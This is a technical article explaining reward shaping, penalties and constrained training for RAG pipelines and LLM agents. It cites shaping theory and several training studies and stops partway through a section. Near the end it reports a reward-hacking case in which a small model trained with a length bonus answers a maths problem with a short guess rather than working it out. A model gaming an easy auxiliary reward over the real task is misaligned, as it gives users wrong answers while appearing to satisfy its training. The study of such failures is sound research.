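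The first penalizes repetition. The program represents each query's meaning as a vector and computes the cosine similarity (1 for identical vectors, lower for less similar ones) between the new query and every earlier one. The penalty is the highest of these similarities, multiplied by a weight that rises from 0.1 to 1.2 over the schedule. This targets redundancy more directly than MMOA-RAG's cap, which would apply the full penalty to five different, useful sub-questions but none to four near-copies.

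The second term is a fixed penalty of 1 per step, with a weight that rises from 0.02 to 0.10. Ji and colleagues also tried penalties of 0.5 and 2, but judged 1 the best balance between run length and accuracy. Compared with 0.5, a penalty of 1 shortened the average run by 1.1 steps and lowered exact match by 0.3 points.

The third term penalizes a search made after the first 30% of the allowed steps if its query overlaps with an earlier one. As written, any similarity above zero counts as overlap. Queries about the same question nearly always have some similarity, so in practice the term penalizes almost every late search. The paper is also inconsistent about the term's weight, which rises from 0.4 to 1.2 in the text but falls from 1.5 to 0.4 in the table of weights.

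Ji and colleagues then trained the agent with different combinations of rewards and tested it on HotpotQA:

| Rewards in training | Exact match | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 8.2 |
| Correct answer, penalty for going back | 56.2 | 11.3 |
| The same, plus the repetition penalty | 56.9 | 10.1 |
| Penalty for going back, charge per step | 55.4 | 9.0 |
| All seven | 57.6 | 10.4 |

Adding the repetition penalty shortened the average run by 1.2 steps. Exact match rose by 0.7 points, but on a test of about 7,400 questions that gain could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the penalty saved steps without hurting accuracy. The full system still took more steps than the untrained one. The 15% saving that Ji and colleagues report matches their comparison with another trained version of EVO-RAG, in which the average fell from 11.5 steps to 9.8.

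MAO-ARAG puts a price on several kinds of cost at once. A planner reads each question and chooses which components to run, such as a query rewriter, a search engine, a document selector or an answer generator. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained only the planner and left the other components as prompted versions of GPT-4o-mini, so this too is reinforcement learning on one model, although that model directs a pipeline. The planner's reward for each turn is

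R = F1 − α × (token cost + turn cost + search cost) − format penalty

The token cost and the turn cost each range from 0 to 1. The search cost is 1 if the chosen workflow includes a search and 0 otherwise, and the format penalty applies to workflows that can't run. MAO-ARAG still limits sub-questions to four, but only through an instruction in the prompts of the components that split questions, with no penalty for exceeding the limit.

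With α set to 0, the system was trained on F1 alone, with no penalty for searching. Average F1 rose from 44.38 before training to 52.91 afterwards, while the average number of searches per question rose from 1.72 to 2.33 and token cost rose by about 70%. The trained planner searched exactly once for questions in the three simpler datasets and between three and four times for those in the four harder ones. Because of the limit in the prompts, we can't tell how much further the number of searches would have risen.

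Raising α lowered both the cost and, in general, F1. Above α = 0.2, F1 fell quickly because the planner began to choose workflows that were too simple. Under the formula, adding a search to a one-step answer increases the penalty by α, so at 0.2 a search has to raise the expected F1 by 0.2 to be worthwhile. In the same paper, plain RAG beat GPT-4o-mini without any documents by only 0.08 on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, and by 0.07 on HotpotQA. With α at 0.2, the planner should therefore skip the search on many questions where it would have helped. Chen, Zhang and colleagues weight their three costs equally only for convenience, and note that in a real system each would convert into money at a different rate.

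Both of these designs penalize the one model that decides whether to search. In a pipeline with several trained components, a designer also has to choose which components to penalize. MMOA-RAG penalizes only the rewriter. *JADE* (2026) describes a system with a planner and several executors that subtracts penalties for reasoning rounds and searches from the shared reward, so they apply to every component. The penalty for a badly formed output applies only to the component that produced it. Sharing the search penalty gives each component an incentive to avoid making extra searches necessary, but it also penalizes components that had no influence on the number of searches, which makes credit assignment harder.

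*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) trains the same three roles as MMOA-RAG but gives them all a single reward. This reward is the weighted task score minus a weighted estimate of the risk that the answer is a hallucination (a fabricated claim). The estimate comes from the generator's internal state, but the full penalty also applies to the rewriter and the selector. Each role has its own trainable weights, which are small add-ons to one frozen model, so a penalty applied only to the rewriter would leave the other two roles' weights unchanged.

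## When an added penalty changes which output is best

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a simulated rider that was trained to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the rider received a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to circle around the starting point, in loops with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It received the bonus on the part of each loop that led towards the goal and no penalty on the rest, so it could keep collecting bonuses without ever reaching the goal.

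Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20 by 20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The agent starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite one, and every step right or down earns a bonus of 1. Over 100 attempts, the agent got worse at reaching the goal. The learning algorithm was working properly, but the bonus had changed which behaviour was best. The researchers used a discount of 0.99, so a reward loses 1% of its value for each step of delay. With that discount, stepping back and forth beside the goal is worth about 50 points, and the goal would need a reward of about 49 to be the better choice.

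Adding an auxiliary reward raises the questions of which behaviour now has the highest expected reward and which behaviour training reaches. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that there are established theoretical answers to the first question under certain conditions, but much less theory on the second. Even when a penalty leaves the best output unchanged, training can lead to a different one, for instance by favouring whichever reward is easier to earn, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes.

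### Shaping terms that cancel out

A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. They considered auxiliary rewards of the form

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step, s' is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, for example an estimate of how close the agent is to the goal. Adding F to the reward is called potential-based shaping, and the theorem is that it never changes which policies are best, whatever potential the designer chooses.

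*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, uses a short track where each step subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 100. A bonus of 3 for each step forward makes that step worth +2, while a step back still subtracts 1. The agent therefore gains a point by stepping forward and then back, and it can repeat this forever. A potential that rises by 3 with each position also adds 3 for a step forward, but it subtracts 3 for a step back. The same loop then loses 2 points, as it would without shaping.

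The cancellation works on any route. With no discount (γ = 1), a run of three steps through the states s0, s1, s2 and s3 earns a total shaping reward of

[Φ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + [Φ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + [Φ(s3) − Φ(s2)] = Φ(s3) − Φ(s0)

This is a telescoping sum, so the potentials of the middle states cancel. If the four potentials are 2, 5, 4 and 0, the step rewards are +3, −1 and −4, which total −2. On a different route from the same start, with potentials 2, 9, 1 and 0, the step rewards are +7, −8 and −1, which also total −2.

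With a discount factor γ, the shaping rewards over N steps add up to γ^N Φ(sN) − Φ(s0). Runs from the same start share the same starting potential, but their final potentials can differ. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first state gives 1,000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ, so shaping makes the first state the better choice whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends.

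In their proof, Ng and colleagues consider one decision at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. Shaping turns this into Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the best action in every state stays the best. As Klassen points out, the same subtraction applies to every policy, including bad ones. Potential-based shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies, a property that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on.

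Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use a construction that shows why. Suppose an auxiliary reward is Δ higher for going from A to C through B than for going there directly, and the task's real reward is Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for the detour. The direct route is better, but adding the auxiliary reward puts the detour ahead by Δ/2.

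The converse guarantees only that some such task exists. A bonus or penalty of another form may be harmless in the designer's task, but showing this takes a separate argument. Ruling out loops isn't enough. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus, which an agent cannot collect repeatedly, can still change which run is best.

### Text that gets one score at the end

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual setup for language models, in which the whole response y to a prompt x gets one score, R(x, y). The starting state is the prompt, each new token is a step, and the final state is the finished response. The argument here leaves aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

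With the final potential set to zero, the shaping rewards for any response add up to −Φ(x). This total depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response to that prompt, regardless of length. Adding it to each response's score under GRPO would have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

Potential-based shaping can still be useful when the algorithm assigns rewards to individual tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a potential based on a model's predictions about length. Shaping with this potential spreads information about the final length over the tokens that led to it, without rewarding short responses as such. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) studies a single model that writes proofs. It treats a potential that drops at the first error as an ideal to imitate, but does not claim the formal guarantee of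 potential-based shaping.

If the shaping formula uses a discount of γ = 0.99 but training adds up rewards without a discount, the middle potentials no longer cancel, and a shaping term meant to be neutral can penalize length. For example, with a potential of 1 at every token before the end, a response of 100 tokens loses about one extra point, and a longer response loses more.

MMOA-RAG's cap on sub-questions gives a rewrite with four sub-questions a penalty of 0 and a rewrite of the same question with five a penalty of −0.5. A potential-based term must give both the same total, so the cap is not potential-based and the theorem doesn't cover it. The same is true of any penalty that differs between two outputs for the same prompt. A designer could make the cap potential-based by subtracting 0.5 when the fifth sub-question appears and adding it back before the rewrite ends, but the penalty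 would then always total 0 and no longer favour shorter lists.

The same problem arises for agents that take several actions before a final score. In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) train a small controller that decides when a frozen language model should retrieve, draft, check, revise or submit. They prove that potential-based shaping only subtracts a constant from the controller's expected score, but that a bonus for a particular action can change the best policy. For example, if submitting at once scores 0.80 and checking first scores 0.78, a bonus of 0.05 for checking makes the unnecessary check the better choice. Yi and Song therefore reward the controller only for the final result. This raised quality by 18.2 percentage points over the original, untrained control scheme on their adapted version of τ-bench Retail, a test of customer-service tasks. That comparison supports training on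 outcomes but doesn't measure how much harm a bonus would have done.

### When a penalty is harmless

A weaker guarantee does cover many penalties. Fix a prompt, and let R(y) be the expected task reward for output y and P(y) its penalty, which is zero or negative. Suppose that one of the outputs with the highest task reward, y*, breaks no rule, so that P(y*) = 0. Then for every other output y,

R(y) + P(y) ≤ R(y) ≤ R(y*) = R(y*) + P(y*)

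The first step holds because a penalty never increases the reward, and the second because y* has the highest task reward. So y* is still a best output with the penalty added. Another output can tie with it only if it has the same task reward and no penalty. The penalty therefore works as a tie-breaker, removing outputs that break the rule from the set of best outputs and keeping the rest.

Designers often want a penalty to change which output is best. The successful rewrite of the Vermont question had two sub-questions and led to an F1 of 1, the maximum, so the cap cannot make a worse rewrite the best one for that question. If a rewrite with six sub-questions would also have led to the right answer, the cap favours the one with two, which needs fewer searches.

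A penalty can change which output is best only on prompts where every best output breaks the rule. Suppose a hypothetical question is about which of six little-known composers lived longest. Six sub-questions, one per composer, give an expected F1 of 0.9, and the best rewrite with four or fewer gives 0.7. A penalty of 0.5 for using more than four sub-questions reduces the six-part rewrite's reward to 0.4, so the shorter rewrite becomes the best output even though it answers the question less well. Whether the best output changes on such a prompt depends on the size of the penalty.

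The tie-breaking condition is consistent with the converse proved by Ng and colleagues because it relies on knowing that some best output for the task obeys the rule. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the full set of best policies in a known task. For an output scored once, the paper's condition allows any change that leaves the original best outputs tied for first place and everything else below them. The tie-breaking condition is looser because it allows a penalty that lowers the scores of some of the best outputs, as long as at least one of them stays best.

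When each output is scored once, subtracting half a point for breaking the rule has the same effect as adding half a point for obeying it, because the two versions differ by the same constant for every output to a prompt. In either version, an output that is best under the shared reward remains best if no other output scores higher on the auxiliary reward. The choice matters when the number of steps in a run can vary, because a bonus at every step favours long runs and a penalty at every step favours short ones.

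A penalty for exceeding a cap satisfies the condition far more often than a penalty on each unit. With a cap of four, every rewrite with one to four sub-questions avoids the penalty, so the condition holds if any best rewrite falls in that range. With a penalty on each search, only the outputs with the fewest searches avoid the extra penalty, so the guarantee fails on every prompt where an additional search improves the expected answer, even slightly. The designer may intend this, since the improvement may not justify the extra search, but the penalty is then a deliberate change to the task.

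A designer can roughly check the condition before training with the penalty. For a sample of prompts, the designer can draw many outputs from a version trained without the penalty, score each output several times, and count the prompts for which none of the top-scoring outputs obeys the rule. A low count is reassuring but not conclusive, because the best output may be one that the model rarely or never produces.

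### Harmless in theory, misleading in training

Preserving the best output does not preserve the order of the others. Suppose that the rewriter can produce three kinds of rewrite for a question:

| Rewrite | Expected F1 | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three well-chosen sub-questions | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Five sub-questions | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| The original question, unchanged | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

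The three-part rewrite is best with or without the cap, so the cap is harmless by the condition above. But if the rewriter almost never generates those three sub-questions, training mostly compares the other two rows. It then settles on the five-part rewrite without the cap and the unchanged question with it, so the cap lowers F1 from 0.9 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues raise this concern about their own theorem. Practical training often stops short of the best policy, so they suggest it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

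The cap can also help in the same situation. If the rewriter occasionally produces the three-part rewrite, the penalty increases that rewrite's advantage over the five-part one from 0.1 to 0.6, which makes the difference much easier to detect in a noisy shared score. Which effect is larger depends on what the model tends to write at the start of training.

Potential-based shaping also changes the course of training, though in a more limited way. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several algorithms that learn the value of each action, shaping has the same effect on the updates as starting from different value estimates. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance or subgoals greatly reduced learning time, but Parr (2024), in the university lecture *Shaping*, points out that a bad potential can slow learning and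 waste exploration, although the best policy remains the same. Wiewiora's result does not apply directly to PPO or GRPO, which adjust a language model's probabilities instead of keeping a table of values.

The theory also differs from a trained model because the proof for harmless penalties assumes that the best output is chosen separately for each prompt, while a language model uses the same weights for all prompts. If the rewriter learns from the cap to keep its lists short on questions where long lists are useless, it may also shorten lists that need to be long. It may even drop from four sub-questions to two on a question where four would have incurred no penalty.

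### Components with different rewards

In a pipeline, the best output for one component depends on what the others do. The selector may do best by keeping two documents with one generator and eight with another. Game theorists call a set of policies, one for each player, a Nash equilibrium if no player can increase its expected reward by changing only its own policy.

Lu and colleagues extended the potential-based theorem to this setting. If every player's auxiliary reward is potential-based, the game keeps the same Nash equilibria, even if the players have different potentials. They also proved that any other kind of auxiliary reward may change the equilibria of some game.

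An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Grześ uses a game for two agents in which the first can take a safe branch that pays 9, or a risky branch on which both agents must then choose between two actions. Matching choices pay 10 and different choices pay −10. Matching choices and the safe branch are both equilibria. If the second agent would choose at random, the risky branch pays 0 on average, so the first agent does better to take the 9, and the second can't improve on that by changing only its own strategy. Potential-based shaping preserves both equilibria, so it doesn't guarantee that training finds the better one. A nonzero final potential, however, can change the equilibria. A potential of 100 at the mismatched end state would turn its −10 into 90 and create a new equilibrium at the worst outcome in the game.

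With a shared reward and no penalties, the components' interests coincide, since whatever raises one component's reward raises everyone's. A separate penalty for each component ends this. Suppose that MMOA-RAG's rewriter can phrase its sub-questions in two ways. One fetches ten varied passages. The other fetches several near-copies of the right page, which makes the page harder to miss but also leads the selector to repeat document numbers more often. In this invented case the averages are:

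| | Varied passages | Near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Share of faulty lists from the selector | 2% | 20% |
| Rewriter's reward | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Selector's reward | 0.58 | 0.42 |

When the rewriter fetches near-copies, it earns 0.02 more and the selector loses 0.16. Training pushes the rewriter towards near-copies because the penalty of 1 for a faulty list applies only to the selector. Using one model for both roles, as in MMOA-RAG, doesn't remove this incentive, because the updates to the rewriter's tokens still use the rewriter's reward.

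Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the penalty. If faulty lists matter only because they spoil answers, the F1 scores already include that damage, and the near-copies are the better choice. If each faulty list also does harm that F1 doesn't measure, such as requiring a repeated call to the model, the varied passages may be better for the pipeline as a whole, but the rewriter's reward doesn't favor them. Applying the selector's penalty to the rewriter too would give both components 0.58 for varied passages and 0.42 for near-copies, so the same output would again be best for both. But the rewriter would then also be penalized for faults it did nothing to cause, as with JADE's shared search penalty.

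The condition for a harmless penalty carries over to pipelines in part. If some combination of policies has the highest possible shared reward and breaks no rule, it gives every component the most it could earn under any combination. No component can then gain by leaving it, so it remains an equilibrium. But a penalty can add a second, worse equilibrium. Suppose the rewriter can write two broad sub-questions, four narrow ones or all six, and the selector can keep two documents or five, with these average F1 scores:

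| Rewriter | Selector keeps two | Selector keeps five |
|---|---|---|
| Two broad sub-questions | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Four narrow sub-questions | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| All six | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Suppose training starts with two broad sub-questions and two documents, and the components improve one at a time. Without a cap, the rewriter moves to all six sub-questions (0.65), the selector then keeps five documents (0.75), and the rewriter drops the two broad sub-questions (0.80). This last combination is the best in the table and obeys the cap of four sub-questions. But with a penalty of 0.5 for exceeding the cap, the first move would lower the rewriter's reward from 0.60 to 0.15. Neither component can raise its reward by changing alone, so the pipeline stays at 0.60.

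## How large a penalty should be, and when a hard limit is better

Breaking a rule is still the best choice if it raises the expected task reward by more than the penalty. Chen and colleagues set the penalty for exceeding MMOA-RAG's cap of four sub-questions at 0.5, so a fifth is worth writing only if it raises the expected F1 by more than 0.5.

Suppose on one question the best rewrite with four sub-questions gives an F1 of 0.5 and the best with five gives 0.9. The penalty reduces 0.9 to 0.4, so the rewrite with four gets the higher reward and the pipeline loses 0.4 of F1. On another question, four sub-questions give 0.3 and five give 0.95. The penalty reduces 0.95 to 0.45, which is still higher than 0.3, so the rewriter gets a higher reward by breaking the rule.

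The rewriter can't know in advance whether a fifth sub-question will help, so its choice depends on the average gain. If a fifth sub-question turns a wrong answer (F1 of 0) into a perfect one on four out of ten similar questions, the average gain of 0.4 is smaller than the penalty, so the rewriter is discouraged from writing it on all ten. If it helps on six out of ten, the average gain of 0.6 exceeds the penalty, and writing it every time increases the average reward.

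A penalty of 1, like the selector's in MMOA-RAG, works as a prohibition. An output that breaks the rule earns at most 0, and one that follows it earns at least 0. A penalty above 1 makes the updates larger but doesn't change which output is best. A trained model may still break the rule sometimes, because training doesn't make every output the best one.

A designer can set the penalty by asking how much gain in F1 would justify the violation. If an extra search is worth making for a gain of 0.02, the right penalty is 0.02, and 0.5 is 25 times too high. A designer can prohibit badly formed document lists without losing anything, because the selector can always express the same choice of documents in a valid list.

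### Steps, slopes and curves

MMOA-RAG's cap is a step, which means that the penalty jumps to its full size at the threshold and stays there. Other penalties grow with the excess, or charge for every unit from the first. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, give formulas for several shapes. Applied to a limit of four sub-questions, they produce these penalties, shown next to MMOA-RAG's step:

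| Shape | 2 sub-questions | 4 | 5 | 8 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Straight slope above the limit | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smooth curve above the limit | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Charge per unit from the first | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |

Under a step penalty, a rewriter that cuts its list from fifty sub-questions to five still gets the full penalty if five is over the limit, so the penalty doesn't reward partial reductions. Lamb and colleagues point out that a step penalty also has no effect under GRPO when every output in a group is over the limit, because subtracting the same amount from each leaves their advantages unchanged. This is most likely early in training, when the limit is tight and the model hasn't yet learned to stay within it.

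Lamb and colleagues tested these shapes on single agents, not on pipelines. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete tasks in simulated apps and to move around a text-based grid. Each task had a budget of turns, tool calls or tokens, and the agent saw the remaining amount after every turn. A task counted as solved only if the agent finished it within budget. They measured how far each reward design's success rate fell below the best design's at the same budget. The table gives the average shortfall for eight of the ten designs.

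| Reward design | Average shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step of adjustable size, plus a slope | 2.92 |
| No reward for any run over budget | 3.33 |
| Charge per unit from the first | 3.75 |
| Smooth curve above the budget | 3.82 |
| Reward of −1 for any run over budget | 6.00 |
| Step of adjustable size alone | 7.46 |
| Run cut off at the budget | 7.56 |
| Straight slope above the budget alone | 14.01 |

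The weakness of steps mattered less than the argument suggests. The rule that gave no reward to any run over budget is a step, yet it came second, and agents trained with it usually went over by fairly small amounts. Most groups probably contained some runs within budget, which is enough for a step to separate good runs from bad ones. The slope on its own did worst, perhaps because its penalty is so small near the limit. A successful run that went 10% over budget lost only 0.05 of its reward of 1. Combining a step with a slope deals with both problems, since the step makes the penalty substantial for any overrun and the slope increases it for larger ones.

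The size of the penalty also mattered. If runs over budget get a reward of 0, going over lowers a successful run's reward by 1. If they get −1, going over lowers a successful run's reward by 2 and a failed run's by 1. Agents trained with the harsher rule generally stayed within budget most often, but they solved fewer tasks within it. Lamb and colleagues suggest that these agents became hesitant near the limit. Most comparisons used one training run per design, so the small differences near the top of the table may not replicate.

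Some designers prefer a penalty that starts gently, such as one that grows with the square of the excess, but this leaves some excess in quantities such as length in tokens. If each extra token is worth g to the answer and the penalty for x extra tokens is wx², the best excess is g/(2w), which shrinks as the weight w grows but never reaches zero. With a linear penalty of wx, the best excess is zero as soon as w is larger than g. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) states more generally that a linear penalty on violations can enforce a limit exactly at a finite weight, while a squared one generally does so only as the weight goes to infinity. Sub-questions come in whole numbers, so a large enough squared penalty would also eliminate any excess of them.

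### Fixed weights and stated limits

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are often the wrong tool for requirements a designer isn't willing to trade away. They recommend constrained training instead, in which the designer specifies the limit directly and training searches for the best model that meets it.

Their main example is a small problem in which no fixed weight works. The task is to minimize cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit of 0.6. Since cos(x) falls as x rises, the answer is the largest x that the limit allows, which is about 0.64 and gives a cos(x) of 0.8.

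The penalized version drops the limit and minimizes cos(x) + c sin(x) for some fixed weight c. This sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, and its curve bulges upward in between, so the minimum is always at an end and no value of c gives x = 0.64. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin(x) is 1, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is well within the limit but leaves cos(x) at 1 instead of 0.8.

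The same thing can happen with a charge per search. Suppose the designer wants at most four searches, and the average F1 for an invented type of question is:

| Searches | F1 | Reward at 0.04 per search | Reward at 0.05 per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Four searches is the best choice within the limit, but no penalty per search makes it the best choice overall. The model does best with eight searches if the penalty is below about 0.043 per search, and with one if it is above that. A fixed penalty of 0.5 for exceeding four searches makes four the best choice, because it reduces the reward for eight searches to 0.30 and leaves the reward for four at 0.60. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only to violations from their criticism, so this argument counts against penalties per search or per token but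 not against MMOA-RAG's cap.

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a penalty weight sets only the rate of exchange between the main objective and the penalized quantity, so the designer has to train a model to find out what level of that quantity results. In one test, a small image classifier had to keep at most half of its own weights active, and finding a penalty that came within one percentage point of that target took seven full training runs. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried gave exactly 70%, and the closest one that met the requirement gave 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. Constrained training hit the target with 15 of 20 settings and reached 84% accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search would probably have found a suitable penalty weight. Both tests used small models, and neither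 involved language.

Another objection to a fixed penalty is that it lets the model trade a requirement for performance without anyone having to say so. If a team lowers a penalty from 0.5 to 0.3, the change looks like routine tuning, but it allows violations that the team previously ruled out. Raising a stated limit from four searches to six visibly changes the requirement, and anyone can check whether the model meets it. This is a good reason for designers to report how often a trained pipeline breaks each rule, whichever method they use.

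### Adjusting the weight during training

The usual way to train under a stated limit is to let the weight of the penalty change. A weight that adjusts in this way is called a Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ. It often starts at zero, and after each batch of outputs the training program updates it:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured level − allowed level))

Here η is a step size that controls how fast the weight λ changes. Suppose the designer allows 5% of rewrites to exceed four sub-questions, η is 0.5 and λ starts at 0.20. If 25% of the next batch exceed the cap, λ rises by 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.10, to 0.30. If the share then falls to 15%, λ rises by only 0.05, to 0.35. Once the share is down to 3%, λ starts to fall because the share is below the allowed 5%.

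This would also have shown whether the rewriter ever needed a cap, which MMOA-RAG leaves open. If the rewriter never needed a cap, its multiplier would have stayed at zero.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, used a multiplier to shorten the answers of single models with 1.5 billion parameters that solve maths problems. For an answer of L tokens and a budget of B, the reward is

R = correctness − λ × max((L − B)/B, 0)

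where correctness is 1 or 0. The multiplier rises when the average length of a batch is over the budget and falls when it is under. Liu and colleagues also put a ceiling on λ so that a correct long answer always scores higher than a wrong short one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, the longest answer has an excess of 1, so λ has to stay below 1.

On four maths benchmarks, the model trained with a length budget averaged 50.3% correct with 2,462 tokens per answer. The starting model averaged 51.1% with 5,176 tokens, and the same model trained only for correctness averaged 48.4% with 3,484. The budget applies to the average length of training answers, so it doesn't limit any single answer. On the hardest benchmark, the budget-trained model's answers averaged nearly 4,000 tokens.

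The reward penalizes only the tokens over budget, because a penalty on every token also encourages the model to shorten answers that are already within budget. When Liu and colleagues tried a per-token penalty, the model's answers collapsed early in training to a few useless words and its accuracy dropped sharply. It partly recovered, but it ended up slightly less accurate than the version penalized only for exceeding a 1,500-token budget (47.4% against 48.3%), and its answers were much longer (3,281 tokens against 2,119).

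An adjustable weight does not guarantee a better result. In tests by Lamb and colleagues, a step penalty of adjustable size did worse than withholding the reward from runs that went over budget. The adjustable step did best only when combined with a slope.

Ramirez and colleagues discuss several objections to constrained training. The most basic is that many penalties reflect a preference rather than a requirement. For example, nobody has shown that a fifth sub-question is unacceptable, so a penalty may match the designer's view better than a limit. A fixed penalty is also simpler to add to existing training code and is often good enough after moderate tuning.

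The weight also reacts to violations only after they happen, so it can repeatedly overshoot and fall back. In the cosine example, plain updates never settle on the right answer, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp them with PI control, which adds a term based on the size of the current violation. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) shows that this amounts to an older method that adds a squared penalty for violations. Damping adds more settings to tune. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another stabilizing measure, rescaling the weights of the task reward and all the penalties to add up to 1.

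Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of how often the model breaks the rule, and a model that meets a limit on its training questions may exceed it on new ones. Fixed penalties share both problems. The added computation is a weaker objection, since the extra updates lengthened training by about 5% in one of Ramirez and colleagues' tests and 2% in the other. A multiplier also doesn't ensure that the task comes first, and a Lagrangian method was among those that failed in the single-model tests in *Multi-Reward Hacking*.

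All of these results come from single models. In a pipeline, each component could have its own multiplier, but the multipliers would then change while the components were also adapting to one another, which could make oscillation worse.

### Limits that the system enforces

Some rules don't need to be in the reward, because the program that runs the pipeline can enforce them. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing rules this way wherever the problem's structure allows it. MMOA-RAG does so by restricting the selector's vocabulary and fixing the number of documents.

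The restricted vocabulary guarantees that the selector never writes prose. Chen and colleagues say it also makes training more stable, because the selector has far fewer possible outputs to explore. But it allows repeated numbers and badly formed lists, so a penalty is still needed.

A stricter filter could remove the need for a penalty. After "Document", the program would allow only numbers that the selector hadn't used yet, and after a number it would allow only a comma or the end of the list. But the selector would then never make these mistakes in training, so it would never learn to avoid them. A penalty is therefore still useful if the model has to work in systems that lack the filter, where it could make these mistakes again.

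For the query rewriter, the program could discard every sub-question after the fourth, which guarantees at most four searches per question. Unlike a penalty, this truncation doesn't discourage the rewriter from writing extra sub-questions, because text that never reaches the retriever doesn't lower F1. If the answer is right, training even reinforces the discarded text along with the rest. Truncation does encourage the rewriter to put its most important sub-questions first, since the answer suffers when the program discards one that mattered. The reward still needs a term for the time spent writing extra sub-questions if that time is a concern.

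Truncation also prevents the model from learning what would have happened past the limit. Lamb and colleagues tested this by cutting off some agents' runs at the budget during training and letting others continue for no reward. The agents that could continue did better, with an average shortfall of 3.33 points against 7.56. Without a cutoff, a run that goes over budget gets a negative advantage when another run in the same group succeeds within budget, which makes its late actions less likely. With a cutoff, those actions never happen, so training can't discourage them. A cutoff also keeps every run within budget, so compliance during training is no evidence that the agent has learned to stop by itself. Cutting runs off does make training faster, because the agents generate less text.

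The fixed total of ten documents limits how much the selector reads but not the number of searches. It also prevents the rewriter from learning that twenty documents would have produced a better answer. If searches cost money, the reward must still include a penalty for them, or the program must limit them separately.

Designers can also write a limit into the prompt, but agents may still exceed it. Lamb and colleagues told their agents the total budget at the start and the remaining budget after every turn. Before training, the larger model still went over its token budget in more than half of its runs.

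A penalty during training can be combined with an enforced limit in deployment. Lamb and colleagues advise keeping a cutoff in deployment wherever the budget is strict, because none of the agents they trained stayed within budget every time. For MMOA-RAG, this would mean letting the rewriter exceed four sub-questions during training, with a penalty, and discarding the extra ones in deployment. If the penalty has worked, the program will rarely need to discard any.

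## How training can favour the auxiliary reward over the task

A language model can usually keep an answer short more reliably than it can get the answer right. If training rewards both, the model may learn to give short wrong answers. *Multi-Reward Hacking* gives an example in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, the model worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. After training on correctness plus a bonus for answers under 200 tokens, it wrote only "Answer: 1".

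Answering only "4" would have earned both rewards in full, so the bonus did not change which output was best for this question. But the model could not reliably produce that output without doing the calculation, and a guess earned the bonus every time.

### An easy reward and a hard one

The researchers analyse this with a simplified choice between a shortcut, which always earns the auxiliary reward, and a serious attempt, which aims at the task reward. (A third option earns nothing and soon disappears.) Two probabilities describe a question:

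- η is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and it is the same for the shortcut and the serious attempt.
- ρ is the chance that a serious attempt earns the task reward when it doesn't earn both.

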